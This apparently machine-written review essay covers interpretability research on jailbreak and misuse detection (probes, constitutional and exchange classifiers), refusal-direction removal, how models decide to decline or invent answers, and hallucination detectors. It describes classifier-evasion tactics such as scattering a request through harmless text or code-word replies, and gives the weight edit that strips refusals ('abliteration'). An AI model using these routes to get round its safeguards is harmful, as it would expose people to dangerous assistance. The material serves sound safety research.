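In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to separate from the questions that security professionals ask. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations from short prompts and conversations. They also tested the probes on kinds of input absent from training, including jailbreaks and prompts of about 900,000 tokens with an attack request among computer code.

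A plain linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The average explains why. If ten tokens score 50 and the other 899,990 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. The researchers' selected probe instead takes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j), with j running from t − 9 to t

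Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j is a learned weight for its relevance. In the example, the window that contains the attack scores 50 no matter how long the rest of the prompt is. The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests. All numbers are percentages, and lower is better.

| Error | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
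| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed long attacks | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed attacks with known jailbreaks added | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as narratives | 42.5 | 20.7 |
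| Overall weighted error | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure Flash was slightly more accurate than the probe, which cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. Another version of the probe had an error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperforms all the language models they tested. The comparison also favoured the probes, because the researchers tuned the probes' thresholds to the error measure and used validation data to pick the best of 100 training runs, whereas the prompted models only returned a verdict. Eight alternative prompts brought no significant improvement.

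Neither kind of jailbreak in the table appeared in the probe's training data, yet the probe did much better than Flash on one and much worse on the other. Known jailbreaks often add text around a request but leave the request intact, so a short window can probably pick it up, but a narrative can spread the harmful intent over many sentences. A detector's success on one set of unfamiliar jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will detect others.

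### Probes alongside text classifiers

A probe and a language model can also work together in a cascade, where the probe scores every case and passes only some to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues found that such a combination could outperform either part alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe handles clear cases and Flash handles uncertain ones. It had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the lower cost is much better established than the lower error.

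Anthropic has tested a cascade against paid attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier system, which used one text classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model reply in code words that made sense only alongside the prompt. So Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt.

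Attackers were asked to find a single method that would extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production queries refused (%) |
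|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

In the last system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of text classifiers.

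Cunningham and colleagues also describe the system as the most robust they tested, but finding only one vulnerability is weak evidence for that. At the text cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, attackers would find one or none almost half the time. The system with the probe also refused 5 in 10,000 production queries, while the exchange classifier and the text cascade each refused fewer than 4.

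The exchange classifier is relevant to Wei and colleagues' prediction about filters. It is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model than the Claude Opus 4 it protected, yet it stopped nearly all attempts. One reason may be that disguising a request also makes it harder for the model to answer well. Two attacks of this kind cut Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The prediction could still hold for disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

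A separate experiment is better evidence that using activations can improve accuracy as well as reduce computing costs. The researchers ran several detectors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work they hadn't used for training. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier, though it flagged more harmless science requests. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

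The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well. The improvement could also have come from using a different and presumably larger model, which is harder to rule out. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 as a text classifier to label the probe's training data, but they don't include it in the comparison. If that classifier improved the combination just as much, the activations would be a way to reuse Sonnet's processing of the text with little extra compute, with no sign that they contain anything a text classifier would miss. A developer might not care about the difference, but it matters for claims about what activations reveal.

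None of these detectors uses SAE features, and Kantamneni and colleagues' tests on other classification tasks give little reason to expect that adding these features would help.

### Defences and harmless requests

A filter leaves a reply unchanged unless it flags something. Fine-tuning and steering change the model itself, so they can affect harmless requests too. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and found that the model also refused a harmless control request in the same format.

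Steering has similar drawbacks, such as the drop in Qwen's general-knowledge score when Ball and colleagues subtracted jailbreak vectors. Arditi and colleagues' original post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, describes earlier work by Zou and colleagues that steers more selectively. It amplifies a harmfulness signal when the signal is weak, which restores some refusals to requests with jailbreak suffixes. This may do less damage, because harmless requests should have little of the signal to amplify. A developer can also write a safety instruction into the system prompt. According to the post, Zheng and colleagues found that such prompts shift activations in a direction that affects refusal more directly than the direction separating harmful from harmless requests. A system prompt may therefore work partly as steering that requires no access to activations.

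These results don't establish which defence is best, because the researchers measured different side effects: refused production queries, general knowledge and replies to control prompts. To compare the defences fairly, researchers would need to adjust each one until all refused the same share of harmless requests, then test them on the same new attacks. Steering also needs an advantage over blocking the reply, a simpler option that is usually available if a developer can detect when a request needs steering.

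### The dispute over the refusal direction's practical value

Arditi and colleagues' post also shows how to remove the refusal direction permanently. For every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The edited matrix can no longer write anything along r̂, so the model behaves as if someone were removing the direction at every step. This requires no training.

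In the comments on the original post, one reader objected that the method did nothing useful better than existing methods. Fine-tuning could already remove a model's safeguards, so the reader saw no new reason to believe the underlying theory. Others replied that the researchers had chosen refusal because it matters in practice, which made the result less likely to be cherry-picked. The reader accepted that this slightly strengthened the case.

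One of the researchers argued that the method needed little compute, since it could jailbreak a model with 70 billion parameters in minutes. The critic doubted that anyone free to choose would prefer it to fine-tuning done well, and said the method would be convincing if it beat the best existing methods under the same assumptions.

In a retrospective, the project's supervisor counts about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which refers to an adaptation of the technique. The supervisor had expected little demand because fine-tuning was already cheap, and now suspects that people prefer the new method because it is easier.

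The method's popularity suggests that it is convenient, but doesn't show that it removes refusals more completely than fine-tuning or does less damage to the model. Its success at removing safeguards also doesn't show that the refusal direction helps anyone defend them. The causal experiments are still evidence about how models refuse, whether or not the method works better than the alternatives in practice.

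### Why a good detector may not explain a jailbreak

A jailbreak detector has to recognise harmful requests, while an explanation has to account for why the model answered one. Zou and colleagues found directions in Vicuna 13B that accurately separated harmful from harmless requests. Adding jailbreak suffixes barely affected that accuracy, even though the suffixes made the model refuse less often. This stability made the directions useful for detection, but it also meant they couldn't explain why the model refused less often.

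The probes in production systems have a similar limitation. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to recognise harmful exchanges, and it can do this without relying on anything that affects refusal. It also combines activations from every layer, so a high score doesn't show at which stage refusal failed.

A measurement that explains one kind of jailbreak could still make a poor filter. For example, a detector that flagged only prompts that suppress the refusal direction would miss jailbreaks that instead strengthen the model's tendency to comply. It would also miss harmful requests that the model was never trained to refuse.

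## How a model decides whether it knows the answer

Chat models also decline harmless questions when they lack the information to answer, but sometimes they make up an answer instead. Research on internal states has mostly tried to explain why they answer rather than decline. The leading explanation is that a familiar name in the question suppresses a tendency to decline.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

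Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. For each, they gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and checked its completions. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. The labels are approximate, since a model can guess a song's genre without any information about the song.

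The researchers then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name, where the model has processed the whole name. They scored each feature as follows:

s = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that respond to unknown entities. To find features that work for all four types of entity, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types. For example, a feature that scores 0.9 for players and 0.1 for songs ranks below one that scores 0.5 for all four types. They also excluded features that fire on more than 2% of random tokens.

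The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma, one responds to real names such as "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another responds to made-up names such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and even to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues checked the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers repeated the analysis. The known-entity feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. As expected, the unknown-entity feature was active more often than the known-entity feature, but in both Gemma models it missed nearly half of the new songs. Some titles may overlap with older text.

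Unfamiliar names also tend to contain less predictable tokens, so the features might track predictability rather than familiarity. But on ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the token's probability was never above 0.07. A stricter test would compare known and unknown names whose tokens are equally predictable.

### Steering a model into declining or inventing

The Gemma features came from SAEs trained on the base model, which continues text and hasn't been specifically trained when to decline. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the same features affect the chat model by adding each feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the template tokens that follow the question.

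Adding the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma decline to answer almost every one of 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. With the feature added, the model even declined to say where LeBron James was born. As a control, the researchers added ten random features at the same layer and strength.

Steering in the other direction can make the model invent an answer. The unmodified model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. With the known-entity feature added, it called him a professional baseball player and supplied a date. Across the whole set of questions, however, adding this feature made the model decline only slightly less often, and it didn't make Llama decline any less often. The evidence that these features can cause a model to decline is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can cause it to invent answers.

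Ferrando and colleagues also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. The model then declined to answer much less often, which suggests that it normally relies on something along that direction. The effects were similar but smaller in the larger Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably reused a signal the base model already had.

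The steering was very strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the activation. The effect varied with strength in one example. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model answered Berlin. With steering, it declined to answer at a strength of 200, described him as a soccer player at 500, and asked for the correct spelling of his name at 700. At 1,200, its reply began with a fragment of a word.

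### Attention during fact recall

When Gemma completes a sentence about a basketball player, it first combines the tokens of his name at the name's last token. Attention heads in later layers then copy his attributes from that token to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues confirmed this by patching activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, two of the later heads promote words such as "Clippers" and "NBA" for Kawhi Leonard, and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic".

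These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature lowered their attention to a name, even a known one, and adding the known-entity feature raised it. In Gemma, the researchers measured these shifts at a strength of 100, at most a quarter of the strength they used to change the replies. An unfamiliar name may therefore weaken the model's recall of facts as well as make it decline to answer. The experiments don't show where the details of an invented answer come from.

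When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones, and steering with the features changed this answer only a little. In this case the features carried information that was missing from the model's answer about itself, although asking the same factual question several times and comparing the answers might have recovered it.

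### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which also traced the hidden-word jailbreak, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and mapped the connections between them. They prompted the model to name the sport played by Michael Batkin, whose name it doesn't recognise. Without chat formatting, the model completed the prompt with "Pickleball", since text of this kind usually continues with a sport. In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

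In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that are active on any chat prompt feed into the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the default unless something else switches it off. Features for unfamiliar names also push the model towards declining. The tokens of the name activate these features and a general feature for first names.

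When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The same circuit may explain how a model invents an answer. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. But it answered when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, naming a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, but more weakly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised his name without having the answer. Once it had started to answer, it picked a paper that fitted his field.

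To see why this could happen, suppose the default push to decline has a strength of 5, and that Jordan's name reduces it by 9, Karpathy's by 6 and Batson's by 1. The push disappears for both Jordan and Karpathy, but the model has the fact the user asked for only in Jordan's case. Familiarity with a name is a useful guide to whether the model has an answer, but it fails when the model has a lot of information about someone without the requested fact.

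The researchers tested the account by changing the activity of the "known" features in each case.

| Question | Ordinary reply | Change to the "known" features | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Increase | An apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Decrease | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Increase | An invented answer |
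| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Large decrease | Declines |

This evidence comes from four chat prompts in one model, and the model made up an answer without intervention only on the Karpathy prompt. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. Contrary to their account, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Most interventions needed strengths well above the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

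A model can also decline to answer for reasons other than missing knowledge. A later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that telling Haiku to role-play as a child made its "I don't know" features more active, even though the model could answer the question in its ordinary role. A feature related to problem difficulty also affected them. An active "I don't know" feature could therefore mean that the model lacks the answer, or that it is playing a character who wouldn't know it.

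### Effects at ordinary strength

Both studies relied on large interventions, which may not reflect how the models normally work. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested Ferrando and colleagues' two features in the smaller Gemma chat model, using only values that the features take on real questions. They first confirmed that the features separate known from unknown entities and that steering with the unknown-entity feature has a strong effect.

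Their main test is called installation. The researchers take a question about a known entity and set the feature to its value on a matched question about an unknown one. They then calculate

installation strength = change in declining after the swap / ordinary difference in declining between the two kinds of question

Suppose the model declines 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of questions about unknown ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. If the swap raises the 10% rate to 15%, the strength is 5/50, or 0.1. A strength of 1 would mean the feature alone can reproduce the whole difference.

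For both of Ferrando and colleagues' features, the swap reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. The model declined more often only when the researchers pushed the unknown-entity feature beyond its natural range. They also tested questions that used an entity's rare alias, which the model answers less accurately than questions that use the common name. Setting the known-entity feature to the value it has for the common name didn't restore the lost accuracy. The tests could detect a real effect, because a refusal direction did change the model's behaviour at ordinary values.

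This seems to conflict with the sharp drop in declining that Ferrando and colleagues found when they removed the unknown-entity direction, but their edit was broader. They removed everything along that direction, at every token and in every layer, while Che and Li changed one feature at the name. The direction may carry other information that affects whether the model declines, perhaps at later tokens. Several features may also share the same information, in which case swapping one of them would do little.

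Che and Li therefore also tested directions computed from the difference between average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the unknown value had a strong effect, but removing it had a weak one. In Gemma, removing it worked better than installing it. Although neither direction passed both tests, models probably use some signal of familiarity at ordinary strength, which a single SAE feature captures poorly.

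Che and Li cite two other audits from 2026 with mixed results. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects invented entities can differ from the one that steers refusal. Vicentino found that steering a single feature in a Qwen model didn't improve calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), and that removing several features increased hallucination.

### Errors that familiarity can't explain

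The account may be right about Karpathy, but a model can also give a wrong answer when it holds the right one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated such errors from ignorance in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each trivia question six times with a neutral prompt. If the correct answer never appeared, they counted any error as ignorance. If it appeared every time, they concluded that the model held the fact, and asked again in four other ways.

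Of the four altered prompts, the mildest told the model to be factual and precise, and the harshest began with three questions answered incorrectly. Across all four, the models wrongly answered 4–24% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. Even the mildest prompt caused errors on 4–12%. For example, Gemma correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but changed its answer to "pentagon" when told to be factual.

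Part of this could come from the test. The neutral prompt contained three worked examples, while the mildest altered prompt contained only one, which gave the model less guidance about the form of the answer. The researchers also looked for an exact match within five tokens, which could penalise a correct answer that came later in the output.

The distinction still matters in practice. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be accurate despite any problems in the text. It corrected 9–51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but only 1–3% of those due to ignorance, since rewording a prompt can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. Any rewording would probably have corrected some of the first group, because the researchers had chosen questions that the model usually answers correctly.

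Fine-tuning can also leave a model unable to use facts it still holds. *MoRFI* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and reports that steering single SAE features recovered some correct answers in models trained only on unknown facts. A comparison model trained only on known facts could already give 72–87% of the recovered answers, so much of the information had probably survived the fine-tuning.

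A circuit that responds to familiar names explains little about these errors. The name is familiar and the fact is available, so the model is right to attempt an answer. The error occurs later, when the model retrieves the fact or chooses between possible answers.

Confident errors are another gap. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. Because it has stored an answer, nothing triggers its "can't answer" features. Simhi and colleagues' method would count this as ignorance, because the correct answer never appears. Their category therefore includes both models that stored no answer and models that stored a false one, and the internal states in these two cases may be quite different.

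The account also doesn't cover answers that contradict a supplied document. A model can misstate the notice period in a tenancy agreement whether or not it recognises the landlord's name. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes two other SAE methods for studying such errors. RAGLens predicts hallucinations in answers that draw on retrieved documents, and SPARE changes how much a model relies on its context or its stored knowledge.

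### Neurons that predict wrong answers

A broader proposal is that invention is one form of a general tendency to comply. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for its source in individual neurons, the units inside each MLP, in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They then measured each neuron's contribution to its layer:

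contribution = length of the neuron's own output vector / length of the MLP's whole output vector

The researchers trained a linear classifier on each neuron's contribution at the tokens that state the answer, with a penalty that sets most of the classifier's weights to zero. The classifier kept fewer than 1 in 1,000 neurons, which they call H-Neurons. On new questions, H-Neurons predicted wrong answers better than the same number of random neurons in nearly every test. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about made-up entities, where their accuracy was 43%, compared with 51% for random neurons.

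To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying them generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading text in the prompt, give up a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, and comply with harmful instructions. In the smallest model, however, agreement with doubting users rose at first and then fell.

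The classifier learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, and its training set excluded replies in which the model declined to answer. The evidence linking H-Neurons to the decision to answer therefore comes from the amplification experiments. Those experiments also suggest a limit to the idea, because a model that follows its prompt more readily, even when the prompt is misleading, should be less likely to contradict a tenancy agreement it has been given. So the same neurons may encourage one kind of hallucination and discourage another.

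*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with stricter labels in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version. The neurons it identified again predicted wrong answers, but switching them off had little effect. On trivia questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons instead lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall may not be specific to H-Neurons.

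The fall in accuracy may be compatible with the claim that these neurons cause hallucination, because Cavus and colleagues count an explicit refusal as an incorrect answer. If switching off the neurons made the model refuse more often, its accuracy would fall even as it made up fewer answers. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show whether this happened.

The selected neurons don't seem to be special. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection. Retraining the classifier on resampled data often selected different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. When several neurons behave alike, the penalty makes the classifier pick one somewhat arbitrarily. H-Neurons are better evidence that the information exists in the MLPs than that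 it is in a few identifiable places.

### Training and grading that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of hallucinations that doesn't refer to activations. In pretraining, a model can avoid false statements only if it can tell them apart from true ones. For an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, the data may offer no way to do so, so some errors are statistically unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist after later training because most tests reward guessing, as many school exams do.

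The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, declining earns 0, and the model has a probability p of guessing correctly. The expected score for a guess is

p − c(1 − p)

Without a penalty, c is 0 and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. If c is 1, guessing has the higher expected score only when p is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the tests that dominate leaderboards, rather than add more tests for hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar incentive in training on human ratings, since raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

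This explains why developers end up with models that guess, and it applies to any model trained and graded in this way. It doesn't identify the step at which Haiku failed to decline the question about Karpathy. The circuit explains what happened inside that one model on that question, but not why training produced such a circuit. The two explanations are compatible, and Lindsey and colleagues say that pretraining leads models to invent answers and fine-tuning teaches them to decline.

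For the same reason, evidence for one explanation is rarely evidence against the other. Gao and colleagues found that their classifiers still worked on the base versions of the models, and cited this in support of Kalai and colleagues. This result suggests that the signal comes from pretraining, but it doesn't show that rewards for guessing produced it, because a model might represent its right and wrong answers differently whatever the cause.

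The best test of the incentive explanation is to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one loses points for wrong answers. This requires no access to activations. If the penalized copy made up far fewer answers at the same level of knowledge, the incentive would matter. If both copies made up answers equally often, the explanation would be doubtful.

To test the circuit, a researcher could collect many made-up answers like the one about Karpathy and lower the "known" features to the values they take for names such as Batson's. If the model then declined to answer, familiarity with the name probably caused the made-up answers. If it kept making up answers, as Che and Li's results for Gemma suggest it might, something else would be the cause.

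A researcher could also test the circuit from the model's text alone, by asking it for papers by hundreds of people, from the famous to the made-up. If familiar names switch off a default of declining to answer, the model should invent papers most often for moderately well-known people, because the default still applies to completely unknown names. If the model instead guesses whenever it lacks information, it should invent papers more often as names become rarer.

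Evidence on rare concepts seems to fit the second pattern better. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models invented more about concepts that were rarer in their training data, and finds that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. But Haiku declined to answer the question about Michael Batkin, so the pattern may depend on how thoroughly a developer has trained a model to decline. The test would have to compare models that differ in this training.

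## Detecting hallucinations from hidden states, from repeated samples and from text

A developer can flag an invented answer without explaining what caused it. A detector only has to score wrong answers higher than right ones, using anything that separates the two. Several papers from 2026 report almost perfect detection from hidden states, but those scores come from answers that a benchmark supplied. Probes usually do much worse on answers that the model wrote itself.

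### How the detectors work

Suppose a model generates the claim that an obscure botanist was born in Leipzig. By the end of 2024, researchers had several ways to check such a claim.

SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is a hidden-state probe trained on statements labelled true or false. It scores the claim about Leipzig using the activation at the claim's last token in one chosen layer.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a second prompt that contains the question and the answer and asks the model whether the answer is true. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "True". A user who can't see probabilities can ask the model to answer true or false instead.

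A method that requires less computation averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the original answer and treats a low average as a sign of uncertainty. But the average may also be low because the model could have phrased the same fact in many ways.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) runs the same question through the model again, perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Another model checks whether each new answer contradicts the original, and the score is roughly the fraction that do. Suppose the original answer was Leipzig, and six of the new answers name Leipzig, three name Dresden and one names Halle. Four contradict the original, so its score is about 0.4. If the original answer had been Halle, nine would contradict it, and the score would be about 0.9.

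Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, first groups the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Leipzig" and "He came from Leipzig" count as one. If p is the share of samples in a cluster, the score is

H = −Σ p log p

over all the clusters. For the ten answers about the botanist, this gives

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

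The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 (about 2.30) if all ten differed. The score measures the model's uncertainty about the question, so it is 0.90 whether the answer under test is Leipzig or Halle. If the model has learned the wrong town and names it every time, the semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT scores are both zero for that error.

When the answer is supposed to come from a document, a detector can compare the two. LettuceDetect, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned on responses in which people marked the unsupported passages.

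### Benchmarks that give away the label

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detectors on six benchmarks. They ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on eleven other open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Four of the benchmarks supply a correct answer and an invented one for each question, so the model reads answers in its prompt that it didn't write. If the invented answers differ from the correct ones in length or vocabulary, a probe can score well from those differences alone.

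Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested how much the wording of an answer reveals by building a control that uses no activations. It measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval (general questions), 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

The control uses the reference answer, which a real detector would not have. It shows that the text contains the label, but a text classifier without the reference might not reach 0.98. More direct evidence of the problem comes from the researchers' own probe, DRIFT, a linear classifier trained on the differences between activations at four upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62 on answers that Llama wrote.

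The other two benchmarks, HaluBench and RAGTruth, consist of responses that models generated freely and people or software then labelled. RAGTruth tests whether a response is faithful to a document, such as a news article. The table gives AUROCs for some of the detectors on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
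| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Variance of activations over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The strongest surviving result is for supervised probes on HaluBench. SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 across the twelve models, while most methods that use activations without labelled examples scored between 0.50 and 0.68 on Llama. The text control reached 0.77 on HaluBench, although one of the paper's figures puts it at about 0.50. With the 0.77 score, the probes' lead over the text control is much smaller than their lead over chance.

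Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark. But in their own results, activation variance scored 0.78 and another method, PRISM, scored 0.39.

*PARALLAX* is also weak evidence against repeated sampling. SelfCheckGPT works only if the samples can differ, but according to the paper's technical notes, the model always chose the most likely token, which would make all ten samples identical. The notes may be wrong, because the activation-variance scores suggest that at least some samples did differ. The study tests probes trained to predict semantic entropy, but not semantic entropy itself.

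### Near-perfect scores on supplied answers

The text control helps in judging other papers from 2026. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 for linear probes on HaluEval's question-answering set. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to fit on a cheap graphics card. Sampling methods did not exceed 0.541 on any of the four datasets.

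Aiersilan gave the model one supplied answer at a time, after the question and a passage with the relevant facts. The model couldn't compare a correct and an invented answer in the same prompt, so the leak is less direct than the one *PARALLAX* describes. But language models generated HaluEval's answers, and the correct and invented ones may well differ in style. The study has no text-only control to show how much they differ.

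Another of its results suggests that surface features matter. A single number measuring how widely the last token's attention is spread in the first layer reached an AUROC of 0.941 in Llama. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the model has combined very little information at the first layer, so the number may instead reflect the answer's length or vocabulary.

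The perfect scores on Aiersilan's synthetic dataset are even less impressive because its 400 items are built from only 78 facts, such as capital cities and chemical symbols, so many of the same facts must appear in both the training and test sets. TruthfulQA, where the probes scored 0.904 to 0.925, is a better test, but the paper reports results there from whichever layer scored best on held-out data, which makes the numbers slightly optimistic.

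Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that a linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.952 across three models and three datasets, again with supplied answers. The only surface feature they checked was length, which never scored above 0.610 by itself. Length is therefore not the main explanation for the probe's result, but vocabulary or style could still explain it. A classifier trained on how often each word appears in the same answers would have been a stronger control.

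The main question was whether elaborate probes are necessary. Projecting activations onto a single direction, the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, gave an AUROC of 0.834. With that direction removed, a probe did no better than chance. None of twelve more complex designs beat logistic regression with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. This comparison is fairly reliable because all the designs used the same data and could draw on the same cues in the wording.

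A probe that works on supplied answers doesn't necessarily detect a model's own hallucinations. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers. When Lee and colleagues applied the same direction to answers Qwen had written, the AUROC was 0.477. The directions for supplied and self-written answers were almost at right angles. A probe trained on Qwen's own answers might still have worked, but it would have had to use different information.

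### Whether the sampling baselines were fair

Aiersilan's comparison with sampling is unfair because the sampling methods use only the question, not the answer being judged. Each question appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with an invented one, so apart from random variation these methods give both answers the same score. Their AUROC therefore has to be close to 0.5, however well they measure uncertainty.

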